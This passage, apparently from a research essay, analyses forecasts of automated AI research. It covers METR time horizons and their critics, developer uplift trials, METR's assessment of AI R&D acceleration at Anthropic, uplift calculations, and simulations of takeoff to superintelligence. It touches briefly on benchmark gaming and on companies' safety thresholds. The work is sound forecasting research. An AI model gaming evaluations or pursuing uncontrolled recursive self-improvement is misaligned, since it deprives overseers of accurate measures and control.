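Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, let alone to a transformed economy. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate for the coder from a three-year horizon to one year, which brings the date forward by 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the current pace. Uncertainty of that size matters little for a 2035 forecast. A larger problem is that AI with a very long horizon might still not meet the threshold, because a company's work also includes deciding which tasks are worth doing.

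The length of a task also depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues tested models on five real problems from METR's code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to solve such problems as the staff who maintained the code, and the models did about as well as one would expect from the contractors' times. If the same ratio applied now, a 27-hour horizon would correspond to tasks that take experienced staff 1.5 to 5.4 hours.

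The gap between contractors and insiders should narrow on longer projects. Contractors spend much of their time on a short task learning how the code works, but this learning takes up a smaller share of a long project. *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* includes a comment that someone new to a field might need two months for a job that an insider finishes in one, or six months in an especially tricky field. The correction may therefore amount to only a doubling or two at the lengths that matter most for the forecast.

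The forum post *The “Length” of “Horizons”* objects more generally to using human time as a common measure of difficulty for all kinds of task. For example, a long multiplication that takes a person an hour takes a calculator almost no time. METR also found that human time was a poor predictor of models' success on questions about videos. Human time correlates strongly with models' success on software tasks, but forecasters can't assume that it does in medicine or management.

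### Tidy tasks and real work

Most of METR's tasks involve software, and they are tidier than most jobs. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR itself had acknowledged: a program can mark every answer, no other agents take part, and few tasks involve scarce resources or heavy penalties for mistakes. Witkin also objects that the sample of people was small and, in his view, too close to METR's own circle. He concludes that the graph shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers.

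To measure the effect of messiness, Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 factors, such as unclear goals, novelty and the need to coordinate in real time. The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. After accounting for task length, each extra point lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. But models improved about as fast on the messier half of the tasks as on the tidier half. On tasks of under an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points in both halves between early 2023 and 2025.

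This is METR's best reply to the objection that its tasks are unrealistic, because a fixed penalty for messiness would delay a given horizon without changing the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues argue that even if their measurements were off by a factor of ten, the trend would still reach tasks of days or weeks within a decade. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, or about a year at 3.6 months each. The reply is weaker for the messiest work, since no task in the collection was nearly as messy as writing a good paper. A commenter on *The length of horizons* raised the same objection and thought METR's checks did not address the post's main concerns. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, notes that one of the METR paper's authors has since defended its central findings against critics of its methods.

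The November update tested models on tasks that depend more on judgement. Models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers, has worked best on tasks where a computer can check the answers. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the three measures that show a speed-up are concentrated in programming and mathematics. *How to game the METR plot* adds that many of METR's tasks in the range of lengths that once mattered most were cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning exercises, which AI companies train for directly. A forecaster who applies the 3.6-month doubling time to choosing a research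 direction is therefore extending the trend to a kind of work METR has not measured.

### What AI companies see in their own work

OpenAI estimates from internal records that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. This suggests that the agents succeed half the time on tasks of about two hours, less than a tenth of METR's estimate of 27 hours. OpenAI's staff know their own code, whereas the contractors did not and took 5 to 18 times as long, which could explain most of the gap.

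The gap is wider at 80% success. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam puts the 80% horizon at about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear requests and faulty tools. METR's chart put Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 4 hours. Naam also uses a general capability index to extend METR's trend to newer models, and gets horizons 33 times as long as the real one at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the real one at Google. He argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicts.

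OpenAI's longer tasks suggest faster growth than its short ones. In March its agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they completed 35% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks. They did better on tasks twice as long, so their horizon in that part of the range more than doubled in seven months. Results on the short tasks may improve slowly because some failures come from missing information or broken tools, which a better model can't always overcome, though Naam's adjustment should remove part of this effect.

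Naam is right that METR's horizons greatly overstate the length of real tasks that AI can handle today. His case that real progress is much slower rests on a few months of data at one success rate. Even if the true 50% horizon is 2.7 hours instead of 27, AI would reach ten work-years by the end of 2035 as long as the 12.9 doublings required take no more than 8.5 months each.

### What 50% success means

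The headline figure counts a task as within reach if the model succeeds at it half the time. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus calls 50% a low bar and argues that the graph doesn't measure reliability at all. A model that gets each part of a ten-part project right 80% of the time will get all ten right only 11% of the time, if the failures are independent and nobody corrects them.

The 80% horizon grew at nearly the same rate in the original study, doubling every 213 days. A stricter standard therefore again means a delay, but its length varies between models. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about a quarter of its 50% horizon, a gap of two doublings, or seven months. On the original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.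 That gap is 3.4 doublings, or about a year.

Many jobs need a 99% success rate. If success fell with task length as it did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that succeeds half the time on 27-hour tasks would reach 99% only on tasks of about 16 minutes. METR can't check such figures because it has too few tasks to measure very high success rates with confidence.

A model can succeed reliably at some tasks near its 50% horizon and fail reliably at others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's public results for 26 models. In 83% of cases, a model's repeated attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed. If success depended only on task length and every attempt were independent, this would happen about 60% of the time. An employer could learn which tasks a model handles dependably and give it those, which makes the model more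 useful than if it had an even chance at every task. But asking the model to retry a task it has failed often won't help.

### Why long tasks give wide error bars

As models improve, they fail fewer of METR's tasks, so a few results can change the estimate substantially. Most of the tasks behind the original figures took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, a range of 3.7 doublings, which is more than a year of progress at the current pace.

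The obvious remedy, timing people on more long tasks, is slow and expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than a million dollars. Timing people on year-long tasks would take a year, during which the horizon would grow tenfold if the trend continued.

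METR is more confident in the trend than in its estimate for any single model. All the models attempt the same tasks, so an unusually easy set raises every estimate and leaves the slope nearly unchanged. This is a good reason to trust the trend as long as the tasks stay the same. When METR changes them, as it did twice in 2026, new models may look better or worse relative to old ones for reasons unrelated to progress.

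### Whether each doubling is the same size

Lewis's point that AI capability has no proper scale also affects what a doubling means. If a benchmark measured the ability to make scientific breakthroughs, going from no success to a little success would transform the world, and further gains would matter far less. Lewis concludes that benchmarks can rank models but can't show how fast AI is progressing or whether progress is accelerating.

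The time horizon does not necessarily avoid this problem, even though it is measured in hours. The hours measure the length of the tasks, and a model that can handle tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as capable. Successive doublings may also represent different gains in ability.

Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty for AI from which models solved it, then compared that difficulty with the time the task takes humans. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's usual curve assumes a steady rise, and correcting the curve moved some models' horizon estimates outside METR's 95% intervals.

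The correction leaves the overall trend intact. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their direct estimate of each model's ability and plotted it against release date, the result was almost identical to METR's chart. They do not dispute the exponential growth, but they see no reason why difficulty should keep rising with task length at the same rate beyond the present limit of about 30 hours. Ten work-years are more than 600 times that long. The horizon could jump if tasks of a few months are hardly harder for AI than tasks of a few weeks, or stall if the longer tasks need abilities that short tasks never tested.

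Lewis's argument therefore weakens the last part of the extrapolation most. Forecasters can still predict when a model will pass a given set of tasks, but the number of doublings left is a poor measure of how much more capable AI must become.

### How the trend could bend

*METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, from tenfold a year towards the older rate of about threefold. Companies had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning from a small base, and they can't keep up that pace once it takes up a large share of their computing budgets. November's doubling time of 3.6 months still equals tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not appeared in METR's measurements by then. At threefold a year, the horizon would double every 7.6 months and reach ten work-years around the end of 2032.

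If the current trend holds, AI would be able to complete tasks of ten work-years in 2029, so a slowdown in the growth of computing power around 2030 would come too late to have much effect on when AI reaches these lengths. The slowdown would matter more if real horizons are far shorter than METR's estimates or if TAI requires a much longer horizon.

Growth could also speed up. If AI became at least as good as skilled people at projects of every length, its horizon would be infinite, which steady doubling can never reach. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, Kinniment and colleagues found that models already usually match or beat the skilled people tested. Skills needed for long projects, such as planning, noticing mistakes and recovering from them, may also carry over from one length to the next, so that each doubling requires less new ability than the last. The failures that Kwa and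 colleagues examined provide some evidence of such general skills. An older version of GPT-4 repeated an action that had already failed in 12 of 31 unsuccessful attempts, whereas o1, a later reasoning model, did so in 2 of 32.

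## Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research

Compute models and trend lines extend the recent rate of progress, but AI now does part of the work that produces this progress. If its share is large and growing, the past few years are a poor guide to the years up to 2035. For example, if progress ran at 1.9 times the old pace from the end of 2026, a threshold that would have been reached at the end of 2040 would be reached in the middle of 2034.

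Labour uplift is how many times more productive AI makes AI researchers. The pace of progress is how fast AI capabilities improve relative to an earlier period. The pace rises by less than the uplift because faster researchers still have to wait for experiments to run and some progress comes from bigger training runs rather than better ideas.

Experts disagree about how much AI will speed up AI research. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes two views. Some observers expect fully automated research and a rapid acceleration, while others regard AI as a mundane extension of existing software tools. There was little good data at the time, and the best of it supported the second view.

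### Trials with software developers

METR ran a randomised trial from February to June 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they intended to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Without randomisation, developers would save AI for the tasks that suit it, which would make it look more useful than it is. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster. Willison (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, quotes METR as saying the slowdown surprised it.

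METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) reports the results for more than 800 tasks:

| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

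A task that takes 18% less time goes about 1.2 times as fast. Both intervals in the second trial include zero, so the raw figures don't establish a speed-up.

METR thinks the real effect was probably larger, because the developers who expected the most from AI avoided the experiment. Some declined to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks assigned to be done that way. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing. Time spent on a task was also hard to measure, because developers often work on something else while an agent does the task. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

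In the first trial, experienced people working on code they knew well got the direction of the effect wrong when they reported it themselves. A large self-reported uplift therefore needs support from another kind of measurement. Later self-reports may not overstate the effect by the same 40 percentage points, since the tools have changed and people have had time to learn them.

Developers can also estimate correctly how much AI speeds them up but misjudge how much it increases the value of their work. AI makes it easy to write extra tests, charts and small tools that nobody would have written by hand, and doing these ten times as fast adds little value. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) therefore asked about increases in speed and value separately. METR calls surveys a flawed but useful complement to other evidence.

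Low self-reports deserve the same suspicion. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey to argue that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was far from automating research. METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought the survey provided little evidence for that conclusion. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no.

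### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct evidence about a leading company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. From 12 August to 29 October, a small METR team examined data on training, computing power, staffing and the performance of unreleased models. It also read internal surveys and documents and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic refused a few requests. Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself. METR therefore relied on Anthropic's records of how well they performed.

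Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI designed to put many benchmarks on one scale. A plain average of scores would not work, because developers test different models on different benchmarks and new models get nearly full marks on the old ones. The index instead estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, by finding the values that best fit this curve:

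expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A good score on a hard benchmark therefore raises the estimate of ability more than the same score on an easy one.

Anthropic's version, called AECI, includes models that the company never released. METR dated each model by the day most Anthropic employees could use it. It found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

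According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure was higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's own document on its model Haiku 5.5 because METR added newer, unreleased internal models. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October. Their scores also made a lasting change in the trend look more likely than a single jump.

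The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Much depends on how much harder the hardest tasks are than the rest. If the gap is much larger than the main analysis assumes, recent models have improved more than their scores suggest, and if it is smaller, they have improved less. Most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. This is a practical example of Lewis's objection to capability scales, since the benchmarks alone cannot establish which spacing is right.

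With other companies' models included, the estimate falls to 1.4. One likely reason is that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, so part of its later acceleration was catching up. The pace of the whole field matters more for dating TAI than the pace of one company, which is a reason to prefer 1.4. But METR had no such access to other companies' unreleased models, so the lower figure probably misses some of their recent progress. A forecaster could reasonably use any value between the two estimates.

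### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

A faster pace does not by itself show that AI caused it. Epoch AI had already found an acceleration in its index and two other measures, and attributed it to reasoning models, which people had developed. People could have made a similar advance in late 2025.

METR confidently ruled out one alternative explanation, that Anthropic had begun to expand its training compute faster. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. It thought other causes played a large role in late 2025 but had contributed less since. Anthropic's researchers disagreed about AI's share. One of those METR interviewed thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another recalled skipping experiments when each idea took a day or two to implement, and said AI had made it possible to try far more ideas.

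That second account suggests that, at present, people choose the questions and AI shortens the work between having an idea and seeing the result. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, although staff described what they called "signs of life". It saw no shortage of ideas, data or computing power that would stop further progress within a year. It had little confidence in that finding because it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

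The staff's own estimates were far higher than METR's. In informal Slack polls, employees put their labour uplift from the best internal model at about 12 on average, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought by clicking an emoji. An earlier claim of a fourfold uplift had already met with disbelief. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that such an uplift would make the AI as valuable to the company as having staff who worked four times as fast without AI, including in meetings and when thinking. The post calls this serial labour acceleration and considers a factor of four very unlikely for the models of that time.

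Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. The full assessment was about 100 pages long, and Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that many of the conclusions matched his own. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

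METR kept control of its conclusions and takes no payment from AI companies, though according to KSL they give it access to their models and free use of them. Anthropic was two weeks from selling shares to the public, but it isn't obvious which answer would have helped it, because a fast pace attracts both investors and regulators. The finding therefore deserves considerable weight as the judgement of informed outsiders but less as a measurement, and the 80% in particular rests on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

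### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

Cotra, who took no part in the assessment, roughly estimates that doubling the pace takes ten times the labour. She reaches this estimate in three steps, which show how much the answer depends on the assumptions.

The first step separates better algorithms from bigger training runs. Their growth rates, measured in orders of magnitude a year, add up to *g*, the growth rate of effective compute:

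*g* = *c* + *a*

Here *c* is the growth rate of training compute and *a* is that of algorithmic efficiency. If *g* doubles while *c* stays the same, the new rate for algorithms must be 2(*c* + *a*) − *c*, or *c* + 2*a*. Dividing by the old rate *a* gives a speed-up of 2 + *c*/*a*. The speed-up is 3 if compute and algorithms contribute equally to the growth, and 2.5 if algorithms contribute two-thirds of it. Cotra's range is 2 to 3. Epoch AI's recent rates for the whole field, fivefold growth a year for compute and threefold for algorithms, would give about 3.5.

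The second step converts this speed-up into labour. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for combining inputs, and gives labour and computing power for experiments equal weights:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ *L*^0.5 × *K*^0.5

*L* is labour and *K* is computing power for experiments. If *K* follows its previous path, the uplift has to be the square of the speed-up, which is 4 to 9.

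The required uplift is sensitive to the assumption of equal weights. If labour had a weight of 0.7, the required uplift would be only 2.7 to 4.8. With a weight of 0.3, it would be 10 to 39.

The third step allows for ideas getting harder to find. The human workforce grows no faster than before, so the uplift from AI has to keep rising to hold the new pace. As an invented example, suppose that the combined input from labour and computing power had to grow by 40% a year to sustain the old pace. Half a year at 2.5 times that pace requires an extra nine months' worth of ideas, so the combined input must be 1.4^0.75, or about 1.29, times as large. Labour has half the weight in the combined input, so it must grow by the square of that factor, about 1.66. Multiplying by the 6.25 from the second step gives an uplift of about 10.

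Cotra compares this uplift to a bubble in which a researcher gets ten days for every day outside. Ten extra colleagues would be worth much less, because they would have to coordinate. She finds it striking that the staff polls gave nearly the same number. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, given how the polls were done and how widely the calculation's result can vary. The calculation also starts from a doubled pace, and METR's other analyses gave quite different figures.

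The table repeats only the first two steps for several of those figures. It assumes that compute and algorithms used to contribute equally and that AI caused all of the acceleration.

| Pace of progress | Source of the figure | Speed-up in algorithms | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | METR's lowest alternative | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 1.4 times | All developers' models | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 1.9 times | METR's main analysis | 2.8 | 7.8 |
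| 2.9 times | METR's highest alternative | 4.8 | 23 |

The amount of code gives a rough check in the other direction. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each contributed eight times as many lines a day as before the company had coding agents. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. If coding was half of a researcher's work, and combines with the other half in a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights, eight times the code means √8, or 2.8, times the research labour. Reversing the first two steps gives a pace of about 1.3. The result would be lower if the code is more verbose or less useful than before, and higher if AI also helps with reading, planning and analysis. The internal models have also improved since June. Still, the code count is more consistent with a moderate acceleration than with a doubling.

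### How far assistance can go

A tenfold uplift is also hard to reconcile with how Anthropic uses AI. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research there mainly by assisting people rather than by contributing on its own.

An AI agent that fails half the time can still save time if its work is quick to check. In a hypothetical example, a task takes a researcher three hours, and briefing the agent and checking its answer takes 15 minutes. If the agent fails, the researcher does the task by hand. At a 50% success rate, the average task takes 0.25 + 0.5 × 3 hours, or 1.75 hours, which is a 1.7-fold speed-up. At 80% the speed-up is 3.5-fold, and a tenfold speed-up would require a success rate of about 98%.

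For a tenfold uplift across the whole job, a person would have to finish a week's research in half a day, which leaves almost no time for work that AI can't do. AI can also add value by running experiments that nobody would otherwise have tried, but people still have to choose among the ideas and interpret the results.

A company with plenty of untested ideas can still progress much faster with AI assistance alone, even if the AI never produces a good idea itself. The index also measures well-specified tasks, where AI improves fastest, so if the pace of progress on the index doubled, progress on open-ended work could speed up by less.

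AI assistance can speed up research only so much while people must direct and check the work. If they still have to do a fifth of it themselves, the speedup can't exceed fivefold. Only AI that also chooses good research directions would remove this limit, so the pace of AI research up to 2035 depends heavily on whether the "signs of life" at Anthropic develop into independent research.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

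Anthropic's policy calls for stronger precautions once AI has roughly doubled the company's pace of progress. Benzinga (2026) reports that in an August report the company said its research was significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast. It also said it was less confident than before because its tests were becoming too easy for the models. A private version of the report, which METR read, put the speedup closer to the threshold, with a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic considered this estimate more likely too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97.

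In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR also thinks the public version of Anthropic's report understated the acceleration. Cotra interprets METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

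METR's central figures alone don't quite support her. The policy compares the current pace both with what it would have been without significant help from AI and with the fastest earlier pace. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 1.18. AI would then have multiplied the pace by 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6. For AI to have doubled it, the overall pace would have to be about 2.7, near the top of METR's interval. The policy's comparison with the fastest earlier pace is also stricter than METR's comparison if Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow.

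However, the policy counts acceleration that Anthropic expects as well as what it has already seen. METR found signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months and that AI was taking over more of the research. If Anthropic expects these trends to continue, it could meet the condition before the measured pace doubles. The evidence therefore justifies the precautions, although it does not establish that AI has already doubled the pace of research.

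The forecasters who had studied the question most closely had expected a smaller speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, according to thezvi. METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, because they thought diminishing returns and the need for ever more computing power would hold it back. After reading the assessment, several forecasters moved their predicted dates for automated research earlier. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace, including where the company stands relative to the threshold.

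## Simulations of AI research that is increasingly automated

If AI speeds up AI research, the better systems that result can speed it up again. Extending the trend at a fixed faster pace leaves out this feedback. To include it, forecasters describe the process in equations, simulate it many times with different inputs, and record when each simulation crosses a threshold.

### When the feedback loop accelerates

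In these models, progress depends on how much labour goes into research, how much computing power is available for experiments, and how hard new ideas are to find. Labour makes improvement recursive, because better software lets a company run more AI researchers, or more skilled ones, on the same chips, and those researchers then improve the software further. But researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, so each improvement takes more work than the last.

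A number usually called *r* determines which effect is stronger. It is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Software efficiency here means how much work AI can do with a fixed amount of computing power.

In the simplest case, AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and a lack of experiments never holds it back. Each doubling of software efficiency then doubles the number of AI researchers. It also requires total research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before. The time it takes therefore changes as follows:

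time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/*r*) / 2

In this invented example, the first doubling takes a year.

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Fifth doubling | All five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times | 3 months | 2.8 years |
| 1 | The same | 1 year | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 2 years | 7.3 years |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 16 years | 31 years |

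Doublings get faster when *r* is above 1 and slower when it is below 1. With an *r* of 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 41 months, which is impossible, so real growth would have to slow down as it approached some limit. With an *r* of 0.8, software still becomes 32 times as efficient in a little over seven years. Progress could therefore reach a nearby threshold by 2035 even if each doubling took longer than the last.

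Researchers have estimated *r* for four kinds of software: computer vision, reinforcement learning, linear programming and solvers for logic problems. The estimates are generally above 1. But these fields are much narrower than AI research as a whole, and the data for the two machine-learning fields cover only ten and four years.

A shortage of computing power for experiments raises the value of *r* needed for doublings to get faster. Suppose that labour and experiments matter equally, as in Cotra's calculation, and that the company gets no more chips. Doubling the number of AI researchers then increases research output by a factor of only √2, and doublings get faster only if *r* is above 2. With an *r* of 1.5, each doubling would take 12% longer than the last instead of 21% less time. The required *r* falls again if better algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments need.

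### Automating coding

The AI Futures Project's AI Futures Model is one of the most detailed simulations of increasingly automated AI research. Its three stages are the automation of coding, the automation of research taste, and the takeoff that may follow once AI does all the research. The forecasters are unsure of most inputs, so the program draws each one at random from a range of plausible values and repeats the simulation many times. Some of the ranges come from data, but the rest are intuitive guesses.

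The model first estimates how much effective compute an Automated Coder (AC) would need, originally by extending METR's time-horizon trend. It then allows for slower growth in computing power and staff, for help from AI, and for the possibility that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last.

In August 2026 the forecasters added a method based on coding uplift, which they now trust most. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the method assumes that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. A simplified version needs only three inputs, which Kokotajlo estimated as a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for the excess, and an uplift of 20 for an AC. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so Lifland and colleagues give May 2028 as the arrival date of an AC.

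The doubling time comes partly from surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose average estimate of their uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. This implies that the excess over 1 doubled about every two months. The forecasters lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because the newest model in the survey, Claude Mythos Preview, was ahead of the long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

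The surveys may exaggerate the current uplift, but this has a limited effect on a 2035 forecast. Kokotajlo considers 1.04 roughly the lowest plausible value. Starting from that value would move the date to spring 2030. If the excess over 1 also took ten months to double, the date would be early 2034.

The third method uses revenue. So far, the leading AI developer's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters extend this relationship and guess how much a company would be earning when it first had an AC. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and how much computing power the company uses to serve customers.

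All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which he found striking. The agreement is only modest support, since the same person chose the inputs for all three and already had a date in mind. The forecasters acknowledge that this may have influenced their choices. Their overall forecasts for an AC in August, assuming that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, differed much more from one another:

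| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three medians are well before 2035, but only Kokotajlo gave a probability of at least 90% by then. With Halstead's inputs, the model gave nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was overconfident and lowered it to 80% to allow for factors the model leaves out.

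### Automating research taste and the takeoff

Once AI writes all the code, a company can set up experiments quickly but still has limited computing power to run them. Progress then depends more on research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments. The forecasters estimate that a top researcher gets about four times as much value from each experiment as a median researcher does. An AI that matches the top researcher counts as a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).

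The time from AC to SAR depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's research taste is when coding becomes fully automated, and how fast that taste improves. Direct evidence about research taste is scarce. Halstead mentions preliminary tests in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did as well as human experts, but the tests used tasks with checkable answers, whereas a research director often has to choose between projects whose value nobody will know for months.

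In some simulations, AI reaches superintelligence within months of SAR, while in others the feedback loop dies out and further progress requires more computing power. To find out which is more likely, the AI Futures Project calculated whether improvements in research taste alone, with no extra chips or faster coding, would make each doubling of research productivity quicker than the last. With Lifland's December 2025 inputs, doublings sped up in this way in 38% of simulations. In the median case, each doubling took 20% longer than the one before, which corresponds to an *r* of about 0.8 in the simple formula.

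Real progress would be faster than this calculation suggests, because companies keep adding chips. The full model gave a 26% chance that AI would go from AC to superintelligence within a year and a 43% chance that it would do so within three years. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the possibility that AI will also automate chip design and production. A later version gave very fast takeoffs a lower probability because it accounts for a company's need to train a new model before it benefits from a better algorithm.

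Kokotajlo trusts the model's takeoff forecasts less than its forecasts of when an automated coder (AC) will arrive. This is sensible, since there are years of data on AI coding but nobody has observed a fully automated research programme.

### The forecast of November 2026

The model underestimated AI's effect on the pace of progress in its first major test after August. Lifland and colleagues estimate from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November. This is roughly the result if the pace has risen by 90% and AI accounts for 80% of the rise (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, a speed-up that large had less than a 4% chance.

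The forecasters responded by filtering the simulations. They kept the old input ranges, discarded the simulated histories that did not match the new estimate, and looked at when SAR arrived in the rest. If AI speeds up progress by at least 1.7 times in 400 of 10,000 histories, the filter discards at least 9,600, and the new forecast comes entirely from histories that used to be in the tail.

In the remaining histories, AI usually has better research taste than the forecasters had assumed. In the median case, it matches a median human researcher by September 2026. Half of these histories reach SAR by February 2027. The dates became later when the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, because most histories that fit the November figure had been accelerating more steeply than that.

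Filtering is a reasonable way to learn from a surprise if only the model's inputs were wrong. If its structure is wrong, the remaining histories may match the observation by chance. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached no strong conclusions, so the February date deserves less weight than its precision suggests.

They also used several simpler methods:

| Method | Date of SAR |
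|---|---|
| Extending the recent improvement in research taste at a constant rate | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| A small model by Tom Davidson, assuming that better software alone can sustain the loop | Some time in 2027 |

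Most of these methods leave out further acceleration from automation, which would make the predicted dates earlier. But several rely on data from Anthropic or on METR's analysis of that data, so an error there would affect many of the results. Agreement among the methods is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among five independent measurements would be.

After considering all this, all the forecasters expected SAR in 2027 and gave a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Lifland's earlier median for SAR was about 2030.

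### Doubts about the simulations

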